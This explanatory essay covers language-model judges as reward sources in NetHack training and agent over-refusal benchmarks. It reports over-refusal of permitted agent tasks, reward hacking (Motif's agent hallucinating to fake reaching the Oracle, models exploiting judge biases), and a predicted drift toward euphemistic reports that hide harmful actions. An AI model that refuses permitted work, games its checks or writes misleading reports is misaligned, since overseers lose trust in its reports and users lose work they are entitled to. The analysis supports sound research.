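Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, trained agents to play NetHack, in which the player explores a dungeon, collects items and fights monsters. Their judge was Llama 2 70B, which often refused XSTest's safe questions under its original system prompt. The method has four steps:

1. NetHack shows a short message on 10% to 20% of its screens, such as "The door opens." The researchers took messages from an existing agent's games and formed 500,000 pairs.
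2. Llama 2 read both messages in a pair, wrote down what it knew about NetHack and its goal, analyzed the messages and answered 1, 2 or "None".
3. A reward model learned to give higher scores to the messages that Llama 2 preferred, using the Bradley–Terry formula. An answer of "None" pushed the two scores together.
4. A new agent played the game and learned from the reward model's scores, either alone or combined with the game's own rewards.

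The researchers adjusted the scores before giving them to the agent:

reward = r(message) / N³ if r(message) ≥ ε, and 0 otherwise

Here r is the reward model's score, N is the number of times the message has appeared in the current game, and ε is the median score. The reward for the second "You kill the newt!" in a game is therefore an eighth of the reward for the first. Messages that score below the median get no reward, so strong disapproval from the judge has the same effect as mild disapproval.

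The researchers' system prompt probably made Llama 2 less likely to refuse. They replaced the default prompt with one that described the model as a "helpful and honest judge of good gameplaying", because this wording helped the model focus on the messages instead of inventing events. They also told it to "Prefer agents that maximize the score in the game, for instance by killing monsters", and mentioned collecting gold and going down stairs.

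A program searched each reply for an answer in the expected format. If it found none, it asked Llama 2 again and dropped the pair if the second reply had none either. The overall response rate was around 90% for most prompts, which would leave roughly 50,000 of the 500,000 pairs without a preference. Klissarov and colleagues do not report how many of these failures were refusals and how many were formatting errors.

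They also do not count moral comments, and the program would have ignored a lecture as long as it found an answer. Neither of the two comparisons they print in full involves a kill. One ends with a caveat, but it is about missing information on the character's surroundings and inventory.

Reluctance could also have gone unnoticed in the "None" answers. If Llama 2 had answered "None" when comparing a kill with bumping into a wall, the reward model would have learned to score the two events about equally.

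### What the judge rewarded

The finished reward model shows little sign of such reluctance. Its highest-scoring messages included "You kill the cave spider!" and "You kill the newt!", along with messages about open doors and hidden passages. An agent that learned only from these scores killed more monsters, survived longer and achieved a higher game score than one that learned from the game score itself.

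This is good evidence against a strong keyword effect because it traces the judge's preferences through to the agent's behavior. If Llama 2 had routinely marked down messages containing "kill", those messages would be unlikely to rank so high. A weaker effect is still possible, since messages about kills may have been more common among the dropped pairs, and an unbiased judge might have ranked them even higher.

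The target of an attack seems to have mattered more than the verb. "You hit the gnome lord!" ranked near the top, while a message about kicking a kitten ranked near the bottom. Low scores did not always reflect violence, though, since "You swap places with your kitten" also ranked near the bottom.

The kitten is one of the pets that accompany players and help them fight. An agent that learned from the game's score killed its pet 99.4% of the time, because doing so earns points and stops the pet from killing monsters the agent could have killed for points. An agent that learned from Motif's reward killed its pet 33.4% of the time (±25 percentage points). The judge's preferences may have protected the pet without penalizing attacks, since a low-ranked attack earns nothing under Motif's formula, which removes the incentive to kill the pet.

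That protection depended on the prompt. When the researchers instead told the judge to prefer agents that engage in combat, the resulting agent killed 150% more monsters than one whose judge received no stated preference. However, the message "Really attack the little dog?" was among those that rose most in the ranking, because the instruction covered combat in general, including attacks on the pet. If the developers wanted the pet to survive, this would be a false positive, meaning that a bad action received a good score.

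### Removing the sentence about killing monsters

Klissarov and colleagues also tested Motif without the sentence about monsters, gold and stairs. The agent still played well, which suggests that Llama 2 could identify much of what counts as progress. Adding the sentence raised the agent's game score significantly.

The test does not show whether the judge became more reluctant to reward killing, because its published result is the agent's game score. That score could have improved because of the advice about gold or stairs. Even the shorter prompt included the name NetHack, a request to state the game's goal and the instruction to judge good gameplay. To isolate the effect of the words "killing monsters", researchers would need to remove only those words, then compare the response rate and the ranking of kill messages. Also removing the game's name would show how the judge treats a kill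 when nothing indicates that the events are fictional.

The later study *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues, 2024) reused the sentence about killing monsters, apparently without testing its removal. Its judges either compared two descriptions or scored one from 0 to 5. Comparisons produced much better NetHack agents than direct scores did, but the two methods performed almost equally well on a set of difficult web tasks, such as selecting the right checkboxes. The gap on NetHack may have nothing to do with violent words, since the game is also much longer and more varied than the web tasks.

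### ONI's labels and MaestroMotif's skills

Motif needs recorded games before training can start. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) introduces ONI, which removes this requirement by having the judge label messages while the agent plays. In the simplest version, Llama 3.1 8B labels a message helpful or unhelpful, and a table stores the label as a 1 or a 0 for use as a reward.

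ONI's prompt repeats Motif's sentence about killing monsters and adds labeled examples. One of them, "You kill the goblin! Welcome to experience level 4", is described as extremely helpful. Because the prompt showed the judge how to label a kill, its answers are weak evidence of how it would label one without that guidance.

ONI also shows that a low score for killing can be correct. In one experiment, the researchers asked for agents that collect gold without killing monsters, and the same goblin message became an example of an unhelpful event. In another, they asked for combat and no gold. The first agents concentrated on gold and the second on fighting.

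Zheng and colleagues do not appear to report refusals or explain how ONI handled unreadable replies. In ONI's simplest version, a message without a label earns zero reward, so a refusal to label "You kill the newt!" would have the same effect as the label "unhelpful". A wrong label would last for the whole training run, because ONI does not relabel messages.

Another version trains a classifier on the labels, which can then estimate the reward for messages the judge has not labeled. When the researchers randomly discarded 99% of the labels, this version performed about as well as before, while the version with the table got much worse. A classifier might therefore compensate for occasional refusals. It would have more trouble if the judge refused to label most messages about killing, because it would have few similar examples to learn from.

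In *MaestroMotif*, Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues (2024) gave separate rewards to five skills: exploring a level, going down, going up, trading with shopkeepers and using altars. Llama 3.1 70B judged pairs of game descriptions for each skill. For exploration, the prompt favored adventurous players, "for example by fighting monsters". The program retried unreadable answers, as Motif's did, and the response rate was around 98% for most prompts.

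Refusals could therefore have affected at most about 2% of the comparisons under those prompts. The response rate was higher than Motif's, but the model, the prompts and the information about the game had all changed, so it is unclear which change helped. A high response rate also does not show whether the judge gave violent events lower scores.

The resulting agent did not avoid combat. One test required it to defeat 25 monsters, collect at least 20 gold pieces while moving between levels, and then try to quit the game. It succeeded 24.8% of the time, while the other language-guided methods in the comparison never did.

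MaestroMotif's prompts also contain rules that sound moral. The trader must not steal from stores, and every skill must avoid angering the character's god. These rules are good strategy too, because angry shopkeepers and gods can kill the character. A judge that marks down theft in NetHack may simply be judging the game correctly.

### Agents that leave harmless computer work undone

No study of computer tasks shows, as Motif does, how a judge's view of alarming words affects a trained agent. The closest recent work measures whether agents themselves are too cautious.

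*AGENTBOUNDARY* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 1,000 sets of four related tasks. The tasks in each set involve the same kind of tools and work but differ in how risky they look and whether the agent has permission to do them. For example, a request to kill every process in a test environment that the user owns looks risky but is permitted. A request to tidy up background programs looks routine but would be forbidden if one of them were another team's database.

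The table gives results for seven of the 17 systems.

| System | Completed permitted tasks that looked risky | Avoided forbidden actions in tasks that looked routine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B Uncensored | 90.2% | 66.4% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 4.6% | 78.7% |

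An agent may leave a task incomplete because it lacks the ability rather than because it refuses, which probably explains SmolLM3's result. The two Qwen versions provide better evidence of excessive caution. The uncensored version completed more than twice as many of the permitted tasks, so the ordinary version probably could have done many of the tasks it left unfinished. The uncensored version also carried out many more forbidden actions. Kimi K3 completed twice as many permitted tasks as GPT-5.5 and avoided forbidden actions equally often, which shows that an agent can be less cautious on permitted work without carrying out more forbidden actions.

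The software around a model also affects how often it completes permitted tasks that look risky. GPT-5.5 completed 28.1% of them in Codex, a coding agent, and 36.6% in OpenClaw, which encourages the model to keep using tools until it finishes. Its record on forbidden actions was nearly the same in both.

*BLINDSPOT* tests agents in conversations that average 14.7 turns. Its over-refusal rates for 13 models range from 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 33% for Mistral Large 3. Those two models also had the lowest and highest rates of unsafe actions, 2% and 58%. In general, models that did more harmful things also refused more harmless tasks, the opposite of the pattern in OR-Bench. On long tasks, models may make many errors of both kinds because they lose track of what the agent has permission to do.

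The benchmark also pairs attacks with "safe twins", closely matched tasks that the rules permit. Claude Opus 4.6 acted unsafely in 4% of the attacks but refused 16% of the safe twins. Because the tasks are matched, this is stronger evidence of misplaced caution than a refusal rate on unrelated tasks would be. But the twins differ from the attacks in what the rules allow, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of a word.

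### Did the benchmarks' judges mark down harmless commands?

Neither benchmark's main results report how often a judge marked down a harmless command because of its wording. In *AGENTBOUNDARY*, one judge decides whether the agent completed the task and another decides whether its actions were safe. If the first judge wrongly failed successful work because it looked risky, the agent would seem more cautious than it was.

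Yang and colleagues compared the judges' scores with human scores. Scores run from 0 to 3, and an agent passes with at least a 2. The human and automatic scores were within one point of each other in 91% of cases for helpfulness and 96.7% for safety. This standard is lenient because a person who gives a 2 and a judge who gives a 1 are within one point but disagree about whether the agent passed.

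The published results still suggest that the judges accepted a lot of risky-looking work. The helpfulness judge passed the uncensored Qwen model on 90.2% of the permitted tasks that looked risky, so it cannot have routinely marked such work as failing.

Claude Opus 4.8's scores put a rough upper limit on the safety judge's false alarms. The model passed the safety check on 99.6% of 4,000 tasks, which leaves about 16 failures. About one of those was on a forbidden task that looked routine. Even if the other 15 were all false alarms on the 404 risky-looking tasks that the model completed, the judge would have wrongly failed only about 4% of them. This calculation assumes that the judge gave a valid judgment on every task. The benchmark's formula leaves out tasks without one, so refusals by the judge would not lower the percentages.

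These judges had advantages that a judge in a training program may lack. They saw the full record of the agent's actions and the resulting state of the environment, and the benchmark specifies which outcomes count as success and which are forbidden. *BLINDSPOT* similarly combines judges with automatic checks of permissions, executed commands and their effects. People review cases where the judges are unsure, but this would miss a judge that was confidently wrong about the word "kill".

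### When the judge should be alarmed

A judge that never reacted to killing or attacking would be useless for safety. The same words can describe a harmless action or a serious mistake, depending on the goal, the target and whether the agent has permission.

| What differs | Entry in the log | Deserves a good score | Deserves a bad score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | "You kill the goblin!" | The agent has to maximize its game score. | The agent has to collect gold without killing anything. |
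| Target | "Killed process 4312" | The process is left over from an old test. | The test has ended, and the system has reused its number for a customer database. |
| Permission | "Killed the overnight job" | The job's owner has approved this. | The approval expired before the agent acted. |

The second row can happen on a real computer because operating systems reuse process numbers. An agent that looks up a number, waits and then runs the command may stop a different program. The command would be identical in both cases, so the judge's input needs to include which program the number referred to when the agent used it.

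*BLINDSPOT* applies a similar rule to permission. It judges each action by the policy and the state of the environment at the time, because an approval can expire or new information can make an earlier plan unsafe. A judge that sees only the final command would have to guess whether the action was allowed.

In an experiment with MaestroMotif, the researchers gave the judge the character's statistics and how they had changed over the previous 100 steps. Without any statistics, the system's performance fell to almost 30% of its full level. The changes mattered too, because the word "hungry" is bad news if the character was full before but good news if it was fainting from hunger.

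Context does not always prevent refusals. Llama 2, for example, refused XSTest questions about video games. The NetHack prompts named the setting and also included instructions on which events the judge should prefer.

### The two meanings of "exploit"

"Exploit" can describe skillful play or the abuse of a flaw. A player might profit from a shop's prices within the rules, or use a bug to sell the same sword twice. An agent might report either as "exploited the shop to earn 500 gold". Using the bug may also be allowed if a developer asked the agent to find and demonstrate such flaws.

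Motif's agent found a flaw in a task to reach the Oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon. The researchers combined the judge's reward with a reward from the game for finding the Oracle. The agent succeeded about 30% of the time, but it almost never went past the first level. Instead, it waited for a monster called a yellow mold, killed it and ate its corpse, which made the character hallucinate. Monsters then looked like other characters, and the software counted the task as complete if a nearby monster looked like the Oracle.

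The game allowed each of these moves, and the flaw was in the check for success. The agent could cheat without any message containing the word "exploit". It did kill the mold, but killing monsters is normal in NetHack. To finish the trick, it had to avoid attacking the disguised monster. A judge that objected to "kill" would have flagged an ordinary move and could have missed the cheating.

Llama 2 could not have spotted the plan because it had compared single messages before the agent's training began. To catch the problem, a judge would need to see the whole sequence and be told that the agent was supposed to travel to the Oracle. The researchers also built a version of the task that did not count success during hallucination, and Motif could still solve it, though less often.

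The agent's behavior also changed when the researchers reworded the grading prompt while keeping nearly the same meaning. The new agent learned to go down through the dungeon to look for the real Oracle. The rewording made no significant difference on the ordinary task of maximizing the score. The wording of a judge's instructions can therefore affect an agent's strategy in ways that are hard to predict, even when neither version mentions the behavior that changes.

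### Scoring morality on purpose

Some researchers want a judge to object to violence in games. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) presents a set of 25 text adventure games for studying whether agents behave morally. The player types commands and reads what happens. The researchers annotated the games so that software could measure an agent's harmful behavior separately from its progress.

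They also gave agents an "artificial conscience", a language model with knowledge of everyday moral judgments. The system subtracted a penalty from the agent's estimate of an action's value if the model considered the action likely to be immoral:

adjusted value = original value − penalty, if P(immoral) > threshold

This made agents behave more morally without reducing their progress in the games.

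The argument for this approach is that many games ignore or reward harm. An agent trained on many of them could learn to treat hurting others as an acceptable way to reach a goal, and might carry that habit into other settings. This risk remains even though the victims are fictional, because the training changes the agent. The NetHack agent that killed its pet 99.4% of the time shows how readily an agent can learn needless harm when the score rewards it.

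Penalizing every kill in NetHack on moral grounds would be harder to justify, because fighting monsters is part of normal play. Whether a low score is right depends on what the developers asked the judge to measure. Jiminy Cricket is meant to measure moral behavior, so a low moral score for an attack is a valid result. If the developers asked only whether the agent made progress, the same low score would be an error. Separate scores for progress and harm let developers see which one lowered an agent's reward.

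An artificial conscience can still judge actions by keywords. For example, it might penalize "kill the lights" as if it were "kill the guard". Because the games come with human annotations, researchers could use them to measure how often a judge flags harmless commands as wrong when they contain violent words.

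## What biased and missing scores do to the agent being trained

A judge's errors do the most damage when they fall on one kind of action. If a judge wrongly fails successful attempts at random, the agent usually still learns the right behavior, but more slowly. Researchers have observed this slowdown in models trained to write code. If the judge wrongly fails only successful attacks, the agent can learn to avoid attacking even when attacking works best. This second effect follows from arithmetic, but no published study appears to have observed it with a trigger word.

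### Error rates and J

Suppose a judge labels each attempt 1 for success or 0 for failure. Two rates describe its mistakes:

- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attempts that the judge labels 1.
- The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of successful attempts that it labels 0.

A number called Youden's index, or J, combines them:

J = 1 − FPR − FNR

A perfect judge has a J of 1. A judge that flips a coin has an FPR and an FNR of 50%, so its J is 0. If J is negative, the judge gives failed attempts a 1 more often than successful ones.

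Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of faulty rewards and explain why J matters. Suppose the judge's errors depend only on whether an attempt succeeded. Averaged over many attempts, an action that succeeds with probability p then earns

average reward = FPR + J · p

If one action succeeds 90% of the time and another 60%, their average rewards differ by 0.3 · J, so the better action earns more whenever J is positive.

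### Random errors mostly slow learning

Many developers train language models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model attempts the same problem several times. Training then makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives equations for this method under random errors. When J is positive, the share of wrong answers shrinks toward zero, though at a J of 0.5 this takes roughly twice as many steps as with perfect scores. When J is 0, the model drifts without improving, and when J is negative, it learns to give wrong answers.

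The researchers tested this by training a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 10,239 Python problems. A program checked each answer, and the researchers flipped its verdicts at chosen rates. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems. The table gives averages over five runs.

| J | FPR | FNR | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
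| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The results follow the predicted order. But training stopped after 1,410 steps, so the experiment cannot show whether the runs with errors would eventually have caught up.

False negatives did less harm than false positives at the same J. A possible reason, based on the equations, is that GRPO divides each score's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. For a problem that the model solves 12.8% of the time, the standard deviation is about 0.19 with false negatives (third row) and 0.44 with false positives (fourth row), so the learning signal is more than twice as strong with false negatives. A trigger word mostly causes false negatives, which would be the less harmful error if they occurred at random.

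Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) ran a similar experiment in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, using a larger model, Qwen3 8B, and 374 simple Python problems. The reward was mainly the share of three tests that the model's program passed. The researchers set the probability that all the test results for a group of attempts would be inverted. The table shows the average reward near the end of training, measured with correct tests on 90 other problems.

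| Groups with inverted results | J | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.890 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.884 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.884 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.870 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.806 |
| 50% | 0.0 | 0.355 |

The untrained model scored 0.487, so training still helped a great deal when 40% of the groups had inverted results. The small losses at 10% and 20% are uncertain. At 20%, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 2.9 percentage points to a gain of 1.8.

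Inverting a whole group reverses every comparison within it. At an inversion rate of 30%, about 70% of groups push the model the right way and 30% push it the wrong way, leaving a net push of 40% the right way. Errors on individual attempts can be more harmful because they scramble the ranking within a group. When Plesner and colleagues inverted the results of 10% of individual attempts, the best reward was 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole groups.

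Random errors can do more than slow learning. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues (2025) flipped the rewards for 30% of math questions, although J was still 0.4. But Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% on a test when they flipped 40%, close to the 75.9% it reached with correct rewards. Developers also often add a penalty that keeps the trained model close to its starting point. Rad and colleagues' equations predict that errors then lower the model's final performance as well as slow its learning, because the learning signal weakens while the penalty stays the same.

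Language-model judges' errors are less evenly spread. Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with a judge that read each program and predicted whether it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's best reward on the real tests was 0.871, compared with 0.900 when the tests supplied the reward. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the reward on the real tests peaked at 0.704, then fell while the judge's scores kept rising. They did only one run with each judge and did not identify which errors made the difference.

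### When the errors fall on one action

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. A random error depends only on whether an answer is correct. A systematic error also depends on something else about the task or the answer, such as a keyword, so a judge that objects to the word "kill" makes systematic errors.

In an example with invented numbers, a game agent can attack, which succeeds 90% of the time, or retreat, which succeeds 60% of the time. The judge never passes a failed attempt, but it sometimes marks a successful one as failed.

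| Judge's error | Average reward for attacking | Average reward for retreating | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 60% | To attack |
| Fails 40% of all successes | 54% | 36% | To attack |
| Fails 40% of successful attacks only | 54% | 60% | To retreat |

The agent earns the same 54% for attacking under both faulty judges. The difference is that the judge in the last row leaves the reward for retreating intact. The order flips when

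0.9 · (1 − e) < 0.6

where e is the share of successful attacks that the judge fails. This happens once e exceeds one third. If retreating succeeded 85% of the time, an error of only about 6% would be enough, although choosing the wrong action would then cost the agent just 5 percentage points.

This problem doesn't show up in J. Suppose the agent attacks in 50 of 100 attempts and retreats in the rest, and 45 attacks and 30 retreats succeed. The biased judge marks 18 of the successful attacks as failures. Its FNR is 18/75, or 24%, so its J is 0.76. The judge with random errors has a lower J, 0.6, but the agent still learns the right action from its scores.

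As the agent attacks less, the biased judge has fewer chances to make its mistake. Once the agent always retreats, the measured FNR is zero and J is 1, but the agent's real success rate has fallen from 75% to 60%. A developer who tracked only J would conclude that the judge had improved.

Correcting the judge at that point might not help much, because the agent would make few attacks for the corrected judge to reward. Rad and colleagues' equations have the same limitation, since training can't strengthen a behavior the model never tries.

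### The same error in comparisons

A reward model trained on comparisons can reverse the order too. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, if attacking wins a share P of its comparisons with retreating, the gap between their learned rewards is

r(attack) − r(retreat) = ln [P / (1 − P)]

Suppose an unbiased judge would prefer attacking in 80% of comparisons, which makes the gap ln 4, or about 1.39. If the judge's bias against the word "attack" turns 40% of those wins into losses, attacking wins only 48% of comparisons, and the gap becomes ln (0.48 / 0.52), or about −0.08. Attacking ranks below the alternative once the bias reverses more than 37.5% of its wins.

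Random mistakes would also turn some of attacking's losses into wins. If the judge got 40% of all comparisons wrong, attacking would win 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56% of them. The gap would shrink to about 0.24, but attacking would still score higher.

A gap of −0.08 would give the agent only a slight incentive to retreat. But the reward model might learn to associate the word itself with a low score and then give lower scores to descriptions the judge never compared. In a system like Motif, where the agent receives only the reward model's scores, nothing would later correct this.

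There is some experimental evidence on uneven errors in comparisons, though it concerns movement rather than words. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) flipped between 10% and 40% of the preference labels used to train simulated robots to walk and run. They flipped labels either at random or depending on features of the movements, such as how similar two movements were. In some settings with uneven errors, a leading method for filtering out wrong labels did significantly worse. In most settings, methods with no filter outperformed it. A filter has trouble spotting such errors because they follow a pattern of their own.

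Uneven errors weren't always worse, however. For one robot, the filtering method worked better with errors tied to the force of the movements than with random ones. The researchers had created these uneven errors, and they found that labels from language models had similar characteristics.

### When the agent can avoid the trigger

Egashira and colleagues directly tested the effects of systematic checking errors by training two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. In one test, the checking program marked any correct answer wrong if it contained a common symbol for displaying formulas. The models stopped using the symbol and eventually did about as well as models trained with a perfect checker.

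This differs from the example of the attacking agent, which gives up its best action if it avoids attacking. Here, a model loses nothing by avoiding the trigger, because it can add numbers without a formatting symbol.

Even avoidable scoring errors can do lasting harm to the model being trained. Gupta and Joshi cite *TinyV* (2025), in which a second model rechecked math answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. The model trained with rechecking scored 54.5%, compared with 51.8% without it. The checker's errors arose in ordinary use, so they probably had many causes, and the trained model may not have found a way around all of them.

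For a trigger word, the likely effect depends on where the judge encounters it. The table gives predictions based on this reasoning.

| Where the word appears | What the agent can change | Likely effect of false negatives |
|---|---|---|
| The task, such as "kill the overnight job" | Nothing | Slower learning, or none if the judge fails every attempt |
| A log written by the game or computer | Its actions | The agent avoids the action |
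| The agent's own report | Its actions or its wording | The agent avoids the action or the word |

In the first row, the judge gives every attempt the same failing score, so the agent has no differences to learn from. Egashira and colleagues make this point about a checker that rejects every answer in a subject area.

A judge may also give too much credit to reassuring words such as "safely", which would cause false positives. In the arithmetic experiments, false positives did far more damage than false negatives. One checker passed any answer that contained a chosen word, even if the sum was wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that a model solved 85.6% of the problems when trained with a correct checker, 64.3% when trained with the flawed checker and the word "Certainly", and 0.6% when the word was "python".

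When rewarded for "Certainly", the models opened their answers with it and mostly kept reasoning correctly. When rewarded for "python", they learned to write code and then make up its output. By analogy, rewarding the word "safely" might do limited harm if agents mostly use it when they have done careful work, but it could do much more if they mostly use it when they have given up.

The number of errors at the start was again a poor predictor of how good the trained models would be. One checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, whether too high or too low. When the researchers changed it to accept close answers that were wrong in only one direction, it made fewer mistakes at first but produced worse models.

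### Four ways to treat a refused score

A training program can enter a zero for a refused score, record a tie, drop the attempt or ask again.

The next table continues the illustration with a judge that is accurate when it answers but refuses 40% of the logs and comparisons that involve an attack, whether or not the attack succeeded. Retreating still earns 60%. Entering a refusal as a tie gives a direct score of a neutral 0.5, and entering it as a zero counts a comparison as a loss for the attack.

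| Treatment | Average reward for attacking | Reward gap learned from comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Enter a zero | 54% | −0.08 |
| Record a tie | 74% | 0.75 |
| Drop the attempt | 90% | 1.39 |
| Ask up to five times, then enter a zero (refusals are random) | 89% | 1.34 |
| Ask up to five times, then enter a zero (refusals always repeat) | 54% | −0.08 |

Entering a zero for each missing score has the same effect as wrongly failing 40% of the successful attacks, and the agent learns to retreat. Some training code does this. In the judge experiments of Plesner and colleagues, the recovered code treated an unreadable reply as a failed test and gave a reward of 0 when a request failed, though the settings allowed up to five attempts. This may have done little harm there, because refusals are probably rare when a judge reads simple Python programs. If the judge reads logs full of words like "kill"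 and "exploit", the same rule could punish the agent for actions whose wording triggers refusals.

In comparisons, ties pull the win rate for attacking toward 50% but can't push it below that, so they weaken the preference for attacking without reversing it. With direct scores, the preference would reverse only if the judge refused more than 75% of the attacks.

Dropping the refused attempts gives the right averages here only because the refusals don't depend on the outcome. Suppose the judge refuses 90% of the successful attacks, logged as "killed the goblin", and none of the failed ones, logged as "missed the goblin". If 90 out of 100 attacks succeed, it would score 9 successes and 10 failures. Attacking would appear to succeed 47% of the time instead of 90%, and the agent would learn to retreat.

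Asking the judge again works well if refusals are random. A judge that refuses 40% of the time, independently on each call, would refuse five times in a row only about 1% of the time. But a refusal caused by the text is likely to happen again, as it usually did when JudgeSense reworded the question for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program still needs a rule for attempts that never get a score.

Tu, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared dropping with recording ties in *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model*. GPT-4o mini judged each pair of robot-arm movements twice, with the order reversed the second time, and the program kept the label only if the two answers agreed. This raised label accuracy from 58.2% to 64.8% and improved the robot's performance, but the robot still failed at its task without further changes to the method.

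The researchers also tried recording a tie when the answers disagreed, but dropping the pair worked better. Many of these pairs came from early in training, when both movements were poor and the judge could hardly tell them apart. But a judge might refuse to compare two logs even when one is clearly better, so although the experiment supports dropping uncertain comparisons, it doesn't show that dropping refusals is safe.

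### Why a penalty can change the best policy

A judge can also take points off an attack without failing it. In the illustration, if the judge subtracts 0.4 from the score of every attack, attacking scores 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 on average and retreating scores 0.6. Any deduction above 0.3 makes retreating the higher-scoring choice.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which changes to a reward always leave the best policy the same. A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions. One safe change is to multiply every reward by the same positive number. Another is potential-based shaping, which adds

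F = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

whenever the agent moves from situation s to situation s′. Φ, the potential, assigns a number to each situation. The discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count, and it equals 1 if they count fully.

With γ = 1, the potentials of intermediate situations cancel when the additions are summed. An agent that passes through situations A, B and C receives Φ(B) − Φ(A) and then Φ(C) − Φ(B), which sum to Φ(C) − Φ(A). If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, the total depends only on where the agent started. Every policy then gains or loses the same amount from a given start, so the additions don't change which policy is best.

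Random errors also preserve the order of the policies when the agent gets one score per episode and J is positive, because they multiply the average reward by J and add the false positive rate.

A deduction for a word like "attack" usually has neither form. The developer could make it potential-based by giving combat a potential of −0.4 and everything else a potential of 0. The agent would then lose 0.4 points when a fight began and regain them when it ended. A judge that penalizes fighting deducts the points but doesn't restore them when the fight ends.

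Bonuses can cause similar trouble. In slides on the theorem, Klassen (2016) recounts an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), who rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle toward a goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles 20 to 50 meters in radius because each lap earned more reward. A judge that gave a bonus every time an agent spared an enemy might teach the agent to threaten and spare the same enemy repeatedly.

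Ng and colleagues proved that any other kind of change may lead to a worse policy unless the developer knows more about the environment, but not every such change is harmful. In the illustration, attacking would still score higher than the alternatives after a deduction of 0.2. But a developer can't tell whether a deduction is small enough without knowing how well the alternatives work, and developers often find that out by training the agent.

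### Learning milder words

Many computer agents write their own reports, so training can change their wording as well as their actions. Suppose the agent in the illustration sometimes writes "engaged the enemy" instead of "attacked the enemy", and "engaged" doesn't trigger moralizing or a refusal from the judge. Attacking and reporting "attacked" earns 54%, retreating earns 60%, and attacking and reporting "engaged" earns 90%. If the agent tries all three often enough, it should learn to keep attacking and write "engaged".

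The closest observed case is another experiment by Egashira and colleagues, in which the checker rejected every correct answer that a language-detection program classified as English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo, the other model, filled its answers with repetitive English words, which made the program misclassify them. Both models got better at arithmetic, but progress was slow at the start because they first had to learn to get past the checker.

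Models also learn to produce phrases that a judge scores highly. According to Gupta and Joshi's survey, *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a training run with a judge that tended to approve responses with a generic opening, whatever followed. By the end, 94% of the model's outputs were just "Thought Process:". In another experiment covered by the survey, researchers deliberately gave judges eight biases, and the trained models exploited six of them after 68 to 478 training steps.

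An agent trained with a judge that penalizes words like "kill" may learn to use euphemisms in its reports, but no published study appears to have tested this prediction. The effect seems more likely in agents built on language models, which already vary their wording, than in a NetHack agent, whose messages come from the game.

Milder wording gets the agent the reward it deserves for a harmless action, but the agent could use the same wording for harmful actions. An agent that has learned to write "cleared a stale session" instead of "killed process 4312" might write the same thing after stopping a customer database. The judge could then pass an action that it should have failed, and a person reading the report might also miss the harm.

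The judge's measured error rate would also fall, because fewer reports would contain the trigger word. In the language experiment, the false negative rate started near 100% and dropped quickly once the models had learned to get past the checker, even though the checker had not changed. A falling error rate can therefore mean that the judge has improved, or that the agent has stopped taking the action or stopped using the word.

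## How to detect the fault and how to correct it

A developer can test for the fault by having a judge model score the same actions described in alarming and neutral wording. Remedies range from changing what the judge reads, which takes the least work, to retraining it, which takes the most. Most published figures come from chat models answering requests. Many remedies that reduced needless refusals also made models answer harmful requests more often.

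### A test with matched pairs

The test needs harmless actions, harmful actions and a way to measure the judge's own inconsistency.

1. Write at least 100 harmless actions in two versions that differ only in the trigger word, such as "killed the stale process" and "stopped the stale process". Use several trigger words and settings, because 100 variations on one process would measure little else.
2. Write harmful actions in the same two wordings, such as "killed the process running the customer database" and "stopped the process running the customer database".
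3. Have the judge score every version several times with the same grading prompt.
4. Score the neutral versions again as a separate batch. The difference between the two batches shows how much the average moves when nothing has changed, much like the repeated calls in JudgeSense.
5. Record scores, ethical caveats, refusals and unreadable replies separately.

Small changes to the grading prompt can alter scores enough to hide the effect of a keyword. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, reordered the descriptions of the scores in a five-point rubric, or replaced the numbers with letters or Roman numerals. Each change altered between 16% and 28% of GPT-4o's scores, even with the model's randomness set to its minimum. Adding a sample answer worth 5 points altered about 45%.

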